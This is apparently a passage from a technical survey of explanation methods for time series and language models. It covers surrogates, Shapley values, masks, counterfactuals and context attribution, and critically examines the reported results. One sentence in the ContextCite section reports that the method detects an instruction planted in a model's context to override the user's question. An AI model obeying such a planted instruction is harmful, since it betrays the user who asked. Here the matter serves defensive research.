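| Engine's remaining life | 0.0488 | 0.0162 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 24.3% |

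On the spam task, LioNets had a surrogate error about 200 times smaller than LIME's, but its scores were only slightly more truthful. Gradient times input, which fits no surrogate, gave far more truthful scores. On the remaining-life task, LioNets again had a smaller surrogate error than LIME, but its scores were less truthful. LioNets ranks second on that task in the paper's discussion but last of four methods in its results.

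The surrogate errors are not directly comparable because each surrogate had to match the network on a different neighbourhood. LIME removes whole words from the text, which can change the network's output a lot. If the noise LioNets adds barely changes the output, almost any surrogate will have a small error. For example, if all the outputs were between 10.2% and 10.3%, a surrogate that always predicted 10.25% would never be wrong by more than 0.0005. Reporting $R^2$ for each neighbourhood would have helped to reveal such cases, but the neighbourhoods would still have differed.

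Altruist has its own weaknesses. It checks the direction of an effect but not its size, so a score of 0.01 passes as easily as a correct score of 0.5. It also changes one unit at a time, so it misses words that can replace each other. A sensor's average can hide a rise early in the window and a fall later. Random signs would fail a single direction check half the time, which is close to the results for hate speech.

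The 2022 revision by Mollas and colleagues repeated the experiments with somewhat different results. On spam test data, 36.3% of LioNets' scores were untruthful, against 33.9% for LIME and 28.9% for gradient times input. On remaining life, the figures were 29.8%, 28.7% and 21.6%. LioNets clearly beat LIME only on engine maintenance, with 35.0% against 45.0%. The figure for the same method can change by 17 percentage points between two versions of a study, so a lead of one or two points means little.

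In the revision, Mollas and colleagues also found that the decoded neighbours did not always remove the original words completely. If a word is present in every neighbour, a regression cannot separate its effect from the intercept. They therefore introduced LioNets WA, a variant that adds one version of the text for each word, with only that word deleted. Adding these plain deletions, which LIME also relies on, reduced untruthful scores on hate speech from 46.7% to 27.9%, below LIME's 36.1%.

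Mollas and colleagues report an overall average of 29.6% for LioNets and 33.6% for LIME. The LioNets average uses the WA variant for the two text tasks. With the original method on every task, the figures in their table average 34.3%, slightly worse than LIME. They mention transformers only as future work, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

Mollas and colleagues also claim more than their evidence supports in one engine example. The network predicted a remaining life of 25.14 time units. When they lowered the readings of the sensor with the most harmful scores, the prediction rose to 29.88, and they write that they had extended the component's life. But they had changed only the data, and the network's average error on the test set was 23.6 units, about five times the increase in the prediction.

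### Adding word order to the surrogate

A surrogate can express an interaction if it has a term for it. For "not good", this is a third term that equals 1 only when both words are present. The fit then becomes exact, with an intercept of 0.5 and weights of −0.2 for "not", 0.4 for "good" and −0.5 for the pair. A reader can see that "good" is favourable by itself and that "not" reverses it. But a text of 20 words has 190 pairs, so a person or an algorithm must select the ones worth showing.

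*REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) adds terms that also capture position, such as "'not' comes before 'bad'" or "'fails' comes directly after 'never'". Its framework swaps neighbouring words as well as deleting and replacing them, so that the surrogate can learn these terms. For "Bob is not a bad boy", ordinary LIME gave both "not" and "bad" high positive scores, as if "Bob is a bad boy" were also positive. With REX, each word had a negative score and "not" before "bad" had the highest positive score.

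Liu and Zhang also used ReX with Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to produce the output. Without ReX, Anchors gave the same rule, the presence of "never" and "fails", for "He never fails in any exam" and for a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails. The network rated the first sentence positive and the second negative. With ReX, the rules differed in how far apart the two words had to be.

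The evaluation of ReX used each explanation to predict the network's answers on 10,000 altered versions of the input. A LIME explanation covered a version if its prediction was strong enough to pass a threshold. On a sentiment transformer, ReX raised LIME's coverage from 10.0% to 51.1% of versions. The proportion of correct predictions among covered versions rose from 80.1% to 95.6%, and the average time per explanation rose from 206 to 248 seconds.

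The comparison somewhat favours ReX, because the test versions came from its own procedure for deleting and swapping words, which ordinary LIME had not used to fit its surrogate. A third test, on a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings, used only nine inputs. The sentiment results are more convincing because they cover 2,210 test sentences, but they concern predictions on altered text and do not show that the network represents word order in the way the terms describe.

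### Fading segments of a time series

For a time series, LIME can treat segments as it treats words and switch each one on or off. Gaudel and colleagues studied what happens when the user makes such an explanation more local by reducing the bandwidth $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is too small, every segment gets a score of zero, even though a curved function looks straighter close up and should be easier to fit. This happens because segments are never partly present, so the altered versions cannot get closer to the original input as $\sigma$ shrinks. If the nearest one is at a distance of 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, its weight is $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$, and the surrogate is in effect fitted to the original input alone.

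Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which fades segments instead of switching them off. Each segment $j$ receives a random level $z_j$ between $1-\sigma$ and 1, and every measurement in it moves part of the way towards a reference $x'$:

$$\tilde x_i=z_j\,x_i+(1-z_j)\,x'_i$$

All versions have equal weight, and $\sigma$ now determines how far the segments fade. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the surrogate's weights approach the rate at which the output changes with each level. For a differentiable network, that rate is

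$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=1}=\sum_{i\in j}(x_i-x'_i)\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for measurement $i$. This is gradient times input, added up over the segment. At very small $\sigma$, s-LIME therefore spends thousands of queries to estimate what a single backward pass would give, and it inherits the saturation problem. It is still useful when the gradients are unavailable, and a larger $\sigma$ lets it look beyond a flat region.

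Gaudel and colleagues chose the $\sigma$ that gave each method its highest average $R^2$. For a ResNet-type convolutional network, s-LIME reached 0.73 on one dataset and 0.87 on another, compared with 0.10 and 0.44 for LIME. These figures again come from different neighbourhoods, and the network's response to gentle fading is easier to imitate than its response to deletion. Gaudel and colleagues also tested a simple model whose important segments they could identify, which gives stronger evidence. The s-LIME explanations covered 87% and 81% of those segments on the two datasets, compared with 73% and 75% for LIME.

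The best bandwidth $\sigma$ varied between inputs. For three series classified by the ResNet, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. If a model's output changes in steps, as a decision tree's does, slight fading leaves the output unchanged and every score is zero. Gaudel and colleagues also say that s-LIME cannot be defined for text, because a word such as "good" cannot be partly present. Someone with access to the embeddings could fade those instead, but the intermediate points would not be words. The same objection applies to Integrated Gradients.

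### Shapley values for regions of a time series

The choice of units matters even more for Shapley values, because it determines how many subsets exist. A recording with 50 time steps and 10 channels has 500 measurements and $2^{500}$ subsets. TimeSHAP reduces this number by scoring whole time steps. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, object that these scores show which time steps mattered but not which channels. Methods that use fixed windows have a similar limitation if each window covers all the channels.

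GroupSegment-SHAP derives its units from the data. It first groups channels whose values depend on one another, including in non-linear ways. It then cuts each group's series wherever it detects a change in the distribution of the measurements. Each unit is one group of channels during one segment. Three groups with four segments each would give 12 units and 4,096 subsets, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly, but the method estimates them from random orderings of the units.

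Kim and Park report that their method gave the best removal-test results on all four of their real datasets and recovered known patterns in artificial data 24.4% better than the strongest alternative. On power-system forecasting, it was on average 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP. The gain on artificial data is least surprising if the patterns span several channels, since the method assumes they do. The groups also describe the data rather than the network. If two temperature sensors move together but the network uses only one, the group score applies to both and doesn't show which one the network used.

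NVExplain, the forecasting method discussed earlier, avoids subsets altogether, but its scores do not replace Shapley values for a particular future step.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses units that an expert already knows. In an electrocardiogram, these are the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract) and the T wave. A patient's age and sex can also be units, so a doctor can compare their scores directly with those of the parts of the heartbeat. The paper gives the example of a 68-year-old patient and a model for detecting thickening of the heart muscle, but the text and the figure caption differ on whether the model found it.

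Their main criticism of earlier methods, including GroupSegment-SHAP, concerns the replacement for an absent region. A flat line in place of a QRS complex creates a heartbeat that no patient has. GRAIL describes each region by a few features, such as height and width, and draws a new value for any absent feature, by default from normal recordings. A generator then produces a plausible curve with those features. The value of a set $S$ of features is the average output over the random draws $\omega$:

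$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f(x'(S,\omega))\big]$$

The software measures a feature's contribution by comparing the output with and without it, using the same random draws both times. With different draws, the difference could come from random variation between the curves instead of the feature.

The scores are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for units that belong to larger blocks. Each score is an average over only the orders that keep the members of a block together. If the height and width of the QRS complex form one block and age is by itself, four of the six possible orders keep height and width together. The scores for height and width add up to a score for the whole complex.

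Rebuilding a heartbeat from a few features loses some detail even when every feature is present. GRAIL reports the effect of this loss as a residual, $\rho=f(x)-v(N)$, where $N$ is the full set of features. Suppose the network's raw score is 2.0 for the real heartbeat and 1.7 for the rebuilt one. The feature scores then explain 1.7, and the remaining 0.3 depends on detail that the features do not describe. Users can turn this remainder into an additional score for each region, which makes the total exact but does not show what detail was lost.

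Menadjiev and colleagues evaluated GRAIL with two kinds of removal test, one that replaces a region with a generated curve and one that replaces it with a neutral filler. GRAIL scored higher on the first kind for all six groups of data, often by a wide margin. On heart recordings it scored 0.83 on the first and 0.37 on the second, and on one artificial dataset it scored 0.87 and −0.18. The first kind removes regions in much the same way as GRAIL does, so a high score on it partly reflects the match between method and test. Each group contained only 20 to 100 series. A faster version that trains a network to predict the scores needs about a thousandth of the computation, but Menadjiev and colleagues found it less faithful on artificial data with weak signals.

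## Masks and counterfactuals

Gradient scores and Shapley values assign every input unit a share of the output. A user may want to know only which small part of the input is enough to produce the output, or which small change to the input would alter the output. Methods usually show the first with a mask, a table of values between 0 and 1 that marks the units to keep, and the second with a counterfactual. Both require searching through altered inputs.

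A mask and a counterfactual can pick out different parts of the same input. Suppose a classifier labels a review favourable if it contains "charming" or "funny", and the review contains both. Either word is enough for the label, so a correct mask can keep just one, and two runs of the same method may keep different ones. A counterfactual edit has to remove both words to change the label.

### Fitting a mask to one series

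Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, fit a new mask to each series. Their method, Dynamask, gives the measurement $x_{t,i}$ at time $t$ in channel $i$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ and blends it with $\mu_{t,i}$, the average of the measurements around it:

$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

A value of 1 leaves the measurement unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with the local average. Dynamask then uses gradients to adjust the mask so that it minimises

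$$\mathcal{L}_e+\lambda_a\mathcal{L}_a+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_c$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_e$, measures how far the network's output for the blended series is from the original output. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c$, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values in each channel, so it penalises masks that change rapidly over time.

The middle term controls the size of the mask. The user picks a fraction $a$ of the measurements to keep. Dynamask sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the fraction of ones is $a$. For mask values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 with $a=0.5$, the comparison list is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the squared differences add up to 0.22. A mask of two zeros and two ones would have a penalty of 0, and a mask of all zeros would have a penalty of 2. The term therefore penalises masks that are too small or too large. To find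 the smallest sufficient mask, Dynamask tries different fractions and takes the smallest one that keeps $\mathcal{L}_e$ below a chosen threshold.

Because Dynamask blends values with their local average, it can find a spike but not the effect of a constant level. If a patient's blood pressure stays at 160 all day, the local average is also 160 and blending changes nothing. An empty mask then preserves the output, even if the network predicts a high risk because of that level. Detecting the level's effect requires a different reference value.

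Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a recurrent network with artificial data in which one of three channels mattered at each time step. Dynamask marked 32% of the measurements as important, close to the correct third, while Integrated Gradients marked 87%. Both percentages depend on the cut-off, which was 0.5 on normalized scores. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the measurements are ranked and is 1 for a perfect ranking, differed less, at 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for Integrated Gradients. On intensive-care data, replacing Dynamask's selected measurements with their channel's average changed the predicted probabilities more than replacing those selected by other methods, though it rarely changed the predicted class.

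Frehr and colleagues describe masking as the dominant approach to explaining time series and consider learned masks more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP.

### Scoring what a new observation explains

A network that monitors a patient makes a new prediction every hour, and a doctor may want to know which new reading moved it. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, address this with FIT (Feature Importance in Time). Let $p_{t-1}$ be the predicted distribution before the new readings arrive, $p_t$ the distribution after all of them, and $p_{S,t}$ the distribution if only the readings in the set $S$ were known. The score is

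$$I(S,t)=\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})-\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{S,t})$$

The KL divergence measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first, and is 0 if they are equal. Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 20% to 80% when all the new readings arrive, and to 70% with the new heart rate alone. The divergence between the 80% and 20% predictions is 0.832, and between the 80% and 70% predictions it is 0.026. Heart rate scores the difference, 0.806. A reading that by itself leaves the risk at 20% scores 0, and one that lowers it to 10% scores −0.531.

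Computing the distribution $p_{S,t}$ requires values for the unknown readings. FIT trains a generator to predict the next readings from the past. It then draws plausible values for the unknown channels given the known ones, runs the network on each draw and averages the predictions. As in the earlier example of two sensors, a generator can recover one channel from another, so heart rate can score highly even if the network uses only blood pressure.

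FIT also explains changes in the output rather than its level. If dangerously high blood pressure raises the predicted risk at noon and both stay high until midnight, FIT gives the noon reading a high score and later readings scores near zero.

This difference affected which method scored highest in tests. Tonekaboni and colleagues used artificial data in which the important channel switches from time to time, and counted only the moments of switching as important. FIT scored 0.171 on the area under the precision-recall curve, and the next best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.041. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a variant of the same data but counted the active channel as important at every step. Dynamask came first with 0.85, and FIT scored no more than 0.70.

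### Explainers trained in advance

Dynamask starts a new search for every input. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, instead train a network once to choose the important words in any text. Their method, L2X, trains two networks together, a selector and a predictor:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a score.
2. L2X draws up to $k$ words at random, favouring those with high scores. The user chooses $k$. During training, a smooth approximation of this draw allows gradients to pass through it.
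3. The predictor receives the selected words, with the embeddings of all the others set to zero, and estimates the original network's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks to bring this estimate closer to the original output.

To explain a new text, L2X runs the selector once and shows the user the $k$ words with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues contrast this with LIME and kernel SHAP, which query the original network thousands of times per text. L2X needs only the original network's outputs. A later section covers a study of trust that used L2X explanations.

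L2X looks for the words $X_S$ that have the highest mutual information with the original network's output $Y$. Mutual information, written $I(X_S;Y)$, measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the output. L2X cannot compute it directly, so it maximises a lower bound that depends on how well the predictor does.

An accurate predictor does not guarantee a good explanation, because the selector can signal the class to the predictor through its choice of inputs. Suppose L2X may select one word per review. The selector receives the whole review, so it could select "the" whenever the review is favourable and "a" whenever it is not. The predictor would learn that "the" means favourable and would match the original network almost perfectly, although neither word influenced that network. In a time series, the mask can signal the class by keeping early measurements for one class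 and late ones for the other.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes L2X's predictor as a surrogate for the original model, and points out that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only if the predictor returns the true probability of each label given the selected words. Such a code violates this condition. Nearly every review contains "the", so if half of all reviews are favourable, the correct probability given "the" is about 0.5, but the predictor in the example returns nearly 1. A user can check for this problem by training another predictor on randomly chosen words, which carry no code, and testing whether it can still recover the output from the selector's choices.

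### TimeX and the information bottleneck

TimeX, an explainer for time series from 2023, also trains a second model alongside its masks. A 2024 successor, TimeX++, dispenses with that model and uses an objective based on the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping as little of the input as possible while preserving what predicts the output. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extended TimeX++ in August 2026 to produce both masks and counterfactuals. For an input $X$, a kept part $X'$ and an output $Y$, the objective is to minimise

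$$I(X;X')-\alpha\,I(X';Y)$$

The first term favours keeping little information about the input, and the second favours keeping information about the output. Both are impractical to compute for long series, so Zheng and colleagues replace them.

In place of the first term, they penalise the probability $\pi$ of keeping each measurement according to its distance from a preset value $r$:

$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{r}+(1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}$$

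The mask penalty is described as making masks small and decisive, but with the default setting for masks, $r=0.5$, it does neither. The penalty is 0.69 whether a measurement is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, and zero when the probability of keeping it is 0.5. The setting for counterfactuals, $r=0.1$, does favour small masks, because the penalty is 2.30 for certainly keeping a measurement and 0.11 for certainly dropping it. Another penalty discourages abrupt changes over time.

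They replace the second term with a check on whether the original network still gives the same output. A masked series may differ from anything in the training data, so TimeX++ first fills the gaps with values drawn from the data's distribution. A generator then turns the result into a more realistic series for the network to classify.

Zheng and colleagues say that this design avoids the label leakage they attribute to TimeX, because the original network makes the prediction without retraining. This removes a predictor that could learn a code, but the generator receives the whole series as well as the mask, so it could restore evidence that the mask left out. Only a penalty for departing from the filled-in series discourages this. When Zheng and colleagues trained without a term that appears to be this penalty, the masks' score for recovering the important parts of an artificial dataset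 fell from 0.891 to 0.194.

With a transformer classifier and heart recordings, the full TimeX++ method scored 0.660 on the same measure, compared with 0.472 for TimeX, 0.418 for Integrated Gradients and 0.328 for Dynamask. But the order depends on the classifier. When Zheng and colleagues explained a convolutional network on the artificial dataset, Integrated Gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ 0.913.

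TimeX++ has a clearer advantage in speed. On recordings of brain activity, Integrated Gradients took about 77 times as long as TimeX++, and Dynamask took about 24 times as long as Integrated Gradients. TimeX++ must first be trained, which took 3 to 15 minutes, so it saves time overall when a user needs many explanations of the same network.

### Explaining through learned components

A mask shows where the important data lie but not which pattern in them matters. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) break a series into learned patterns, called concepts, and test what happens when one changes. They train a sparse autoencoder, in which one network encodes a series as a long list of component values, most of them zero, and another decodes the list back into a series. Each component has its own learned threshold, and values that don't exceed it are set to zero. With a threshold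 of 0.5, for example, 0.8 stays 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.

For an input $x$ with components $c=\mathcal{E}(x)$ and a decoder $g$, the basic training objective is

$$\lVert x-g(c)\rVert^2+\eta\,\lVert c\rVert_0$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the series. The second counts the active components, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the method favours using fewer of them.

This objective does not involve the model being explained. Oublal and colleagues warn that a feature present in an encoding may not affect a prediction. To test whether a component matters, TimeSAE changes it, decodes the new list and runs the model on the result. For example, a component might represent the morning peak in electricity demand. If the model forecasts 50 units for the rebuilt series and 42 after TimeSAE sets the component to zero, the morning peak raises the forecast by 8 units. The procedure needs only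 the model's outputs. An additional training term compares these outputs, so that the same change to a component has similar effects in different series.

Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE ranks the effects of such changes correctly if its approximation error is small enough relative to the gap between the effects. If two changes truly shift the output by 0.10 and 0.08, errors of 0.02 in opposite directions would reverse their order. The proof concerns averages over a dataset, so it does not guarantee that a local explanation is correct. A component with the largest average effect may have little effect on the one series a user wants to explain.

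### Searching for a counterfactual

TimeSAE can produce counterfactuals by changing its components, but most methods search for an edit to the original input. In text, the edit has to consist of real words. MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters introduced in 2021, trains a language model to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given label. To explain a prediction, it removes the words with the highest gradient scores, has the language model fill the gaps to fit a different label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It repeats this with more or fewer gaps to find a small edit that works.

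In the film sentence used earlier, MiCE might replace "good" with "dull". Such an edit has been shown to change the classifier's prediction, whereas the counterfactual words from LioNets come from a surrogate's weights and may barely affect the output. But MiCE's editor generates words that suit the new label, and some of them may not be needed to change the prediction. If it changes "very good" to "painfully dull", the edit alone does not show whether "dull" would have been enough.

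For time series, Schlegel and Seidl trace many methods to a formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 for tabular data. It looks for an altered series $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the desired label $y'$, and $d$ measures the distance from the original series. The search often changes nearly every measurement slightly, so the result is very close to the original, but a reader can hardly tell what changed.

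Native Guide builds counterfactuals from real data. It finds the most similar series with a different label, uses an attribution to choose an important segment, and adapts the corresponding segment from the other series. Schlegel and Seidl use recordings from a car sensor to illustrate how this differs from a gradient search. The gradient search might lower the whole curve slightly, whereas Native Guide might replace one oscillation around step 100. The replacement looks realistic because it comes from a real recording, but the method depends on having a suitable neighbour in the dataset.

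CoMTE is designed for time series with several channels and looks for a subset of channels whose replacement would change the label. If replacing only the temperature in a machine's record changes "faulty" to "normal", an engineer knows which sensor to examine. The explanation does not show when the temperature mattered, because CoMTE typically changes whole channels.

### Four measures that conflict

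Researchers judge counterfactuals on four main properties:

- **Validity** is the proportion of attempts that produce the desired label.
- **Closeness** is the distance between the original and the altered input, such as the average absolute change per measurement.
- **Sparsity** refers to how little of the input changes. Zheng and colleagues report the proportion that does change under this name, so lower values are better in their tables.
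- **Realism**, which many papers call plausibility, is the similarity to data that could occur in practice.

How close a counterfactual is to the original series depends on the distance formula. Changing 4 measurements by 5 units each gives the same Euclidean distance, 10, as changing 100 measurements by 1 unit each, but the sums of absolute changes are 20 and 100. Neither distance depends on whether the changed measurements are adjacent or scattered through the series.

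Zheng and colleagues compared five methods on single-channel heart recordings of 360 measurements each. AB-CF uses attention to choose what to edit, M-CELS learns an importance map, and CONFETTI searches for segments to replace.

| Method | Validity | Average probability of new label | Proportion changed | Average change per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.275 |
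| AB-CF | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.189 |
| CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.084 | 0.251 |
| M-CELS | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.013 |

CoMTE always changed the label, but it works by replacing channels. Because these recordings have only one channel, it replaced the whole recording with a different heartbeat. Even if that heartbeat is realistic, it doesn't help much to show which part of the original led to the prediction. M-CELS made by far the smallest changes, but more than three-quarters of them failed to produce the desired label.

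CONFETTI is a weaker compromise than it first appears, because its counterfactuals only just crossed the boundary between the two labels, with an average probability of 0.505. In tests on two artificial datasets, adding random noise to its counterfactuals sharply reduced their validity, while the validity of TimeX++'s counterfactuals stayed above 0.8 even with noise in half of the time steps.

TimeX++ changed only 8.4% of the recording, but it changed each altered measurement by about 3.0 on average (the average change divided by the proportion changed), roughly ten times the figure for CoMTE, AB-CF or CONFETTI. Zheng and colleagues say that their method stays much closer to the original than AB-CF does, but that is not true here. Their comparison of counterfactuals also does not measure realism, so it does not show whether a heart could produce such large local changes.

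### The state of the field in 2026

Schlegel and Seidl compare six families of methods for time-series counterfactuals and conclude that none is best in every respect. In their own tests, evolutionary methods, which repeatedly modify and select candidate series, changed as little as 10% of a series, whereas unconstrained optimization could change over 70%. Evolutionary methods can also offer several alternatives, but one explanation may take minutes or hours. According to the survey, reported validity is near 100% for many methods, so it rarely separates them. However, a method can do far worse in another team's comparison, as M-CELS did.

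A counterfactual can be unrealistic even when every segment comes from real data. Few methods ensure that it preserves a long-term trend or a seasonal cycle. Most also do not coordinate changes across channels, so a counterfactual might lower a machine's temperature while leaving its power consumption unchanged. Counterfactuals are also hard to use as advice because nobody can change past measurements. A useful recommendation would have to describe a feasible action and its later effects.

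Schlegel and Seidl say that most research has focused on algorithms rather than on the people who use them. They call for studies of whether clinicians and other experts find these explanations useful, though they do not count the existing user studies. They mention human evaluations of realism for two recent methods, GLACIER and Time-CF. Such evaluations can show that a curve looks believable, but not that it helps a doctor understand the model or decide when to follow it.

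## Explaining generated text

Masks and counterfactuals explain a single output, such as a label. When a language model writes a paragraph, each token is a separate output that depends on the tokens before it. The prompt may also contain whole documents, so removing its words one at a time can take thousands of runs of the model.

### The probability of a fixed response

Most methods for generated text keep the response that the model wrote and explain how probable it was. For a context $C$, such as a set of retrieved articles, a question $Q$ and a response $R$ with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the target is

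$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

The software feeds the finished response back into the model, so one forward pass gives the probability of every token. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole response. If deleting a sentence from the context lowers the second probability to 0.05, the product falls to 0.036 and its natural logarithm falls by 2.3, which is the sentence's leave-one-out score.

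To explain one sentence of the response, the software adds up only the terms for that sentence and leaves the earlier part of the response in place. Gradient methods can use the same target, but they may need more computation for longer passages. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained.

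The log-probability being explained depends on the exact wording of the answer. If deleting a sentence from the input leads the model to express the same fact in other words, the log-probability of the original wording falls even though the content of the answer stays the same.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that lead a model to generate a statement from sources that support the statement. If an article reports that profits fell and the model writes that they rose, no sentence supports the claim, but the sentence the model misread caused it. The method is designed to find causes, so it should point to that sentence, where a reader can find the mistake.

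### ContextCite

ContextCite computes its scores in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random half of them on average and compute the probability $p$ of the original response. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and therefore suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model with the lasso. Its weights are the scores.

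This method is close to LIME with sentences as units, except that versions near the original text get no extra weight. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but 32 runs were enough. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 outputs, but the lasso can when only a few sentences matter, and in this example two did.

Removing many sentences at once helps when the context contains repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the converted probability is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, while an equally weighted linear fit over the four combinations gives each a score of 2. However, the fitted scores describe how the model behaves with about half of its context missing, which may differ from how it used the full context.

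Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. They measured the fall in log-probability after removing the highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The correlation measure favours ContextCite because the method is fitted to the same kind of random removals.

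The scores can also reveal an attack. When someone planted an instruction in the context to override the user's question, ContextCite ranked that instruction the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Cheaper successors

ContextCite needs new runs for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with AT2, which learns once how far to rely on each attention head, one of the parallel attention mechanisms in a layer. The score of source $s$ is

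$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. Training chooses the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ that best predict the effects of random removals. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 forward passes. After that, an attribution takes less than half the time of one forward pass, so AT2 starts to save computation over a 32-run ContextCite after about 2,000 responses.

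AT2 performed about as well as a separate linear fit with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging the attention of all heads did badly. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of removal when each head has its own coefficient, even if their average is misleading.

Other successors reduce the number of runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores by using a smaller stand-in model and scoring groups of sources before individual ones. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which segments to test next, and reports up to 30% fewer queries with no loss of quality. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) finds that ContextCite with 32 runs needs less computation than its own method for contexts of more than 32 sentences, but is less accurate.

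Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all leave-one-out values with a number of runs that does not depend on the length of the prompt. They replace deletion with a setting $w_i$ that fades token $i$ out of the attention layers, from 0 (present) to 1 (absent). If $\varphi(w)$ is the log-probability of the response, then removing token $i$ gives

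$$\varphi(e_i)=\varphi(0)+\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial w_i}(0)+\text{higher-order terms}$$

where $e_i$ fades out only token $i$. One backward pass gives the derivative for every token. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives along random directions, then tests directly the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of runs grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many.

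The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, which depends partly on how the software fades tokens out. Liaw and colleagues found that these terms shrank at a rate consistent with this condition in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a retrieval task.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single backward calculation. Much like DeepLIFT, it multiplies the change in each token's embedding by a slope passed back through the network. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the change in the response's log-probability when all the tokens being explained are masked. In tests of finding a planted sentence in a long text, its recall was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method, FlashTrace.

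### Influence through intermediate sentences

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens each and gives 2 pens away. The model writes "Ann has 12 pens" and then "After giving away 2, she has 10." When explaining the last sentence, the software keeps "Ann has 12 pens" in place. Removing the information about the boxes may then have almost no effect, even though the 12 came from it.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with CAGE. The nodes of its graph are prompt sentences and generated sentences, not units inside the network. For each generated sentence, an existing attribution method scores all the earlier sentences, including those the model wrote. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If $A_{t,j}$ is the resulting share of sentence $j$ in sentence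 $t$, the total share of prompt sentence $p$ is

$$a_{t,p}=A_{t,p}+\sum_{j<t}A_{t,j}\,a_{j,p}$$

where $j$ runs over the sentences generated before $t$. Suppose "Ann has 12 pens" depends equally on the first two prompt sentences, while the final answer depends 70% on "Ann has 12 pens" and 30% on the sentence about giving pens away. The first two prompt sentences then get 0.35 each and the third gets 0.30. Counting only direct influence, the first two would get nothing.

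This calculation assumes that influence multiplies along each path. Testing this would require changing the number of boxes and letting the model write its reasoning again. Because the scaling makes the prompt sentences' shares always add up to 1, CAGE attributes the whole answer to the prompt even if the model recalled it from training. Setting negative scores to zero also hides sentences that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice on the grounds that negative shares made the propagated scores unstable. They present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

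They compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores from the prompt. The removal test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measures the area under the curve of the response's probability. A lower area means that the important sentences came earlier in the ranking. There were three datasets:

- MorehopQA has questions that need several steps of reasoning over a long text.
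- Facts asks for three of nine Wikipedia claims to be repeated, and the explanation covers two of them.
- Math has school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added.

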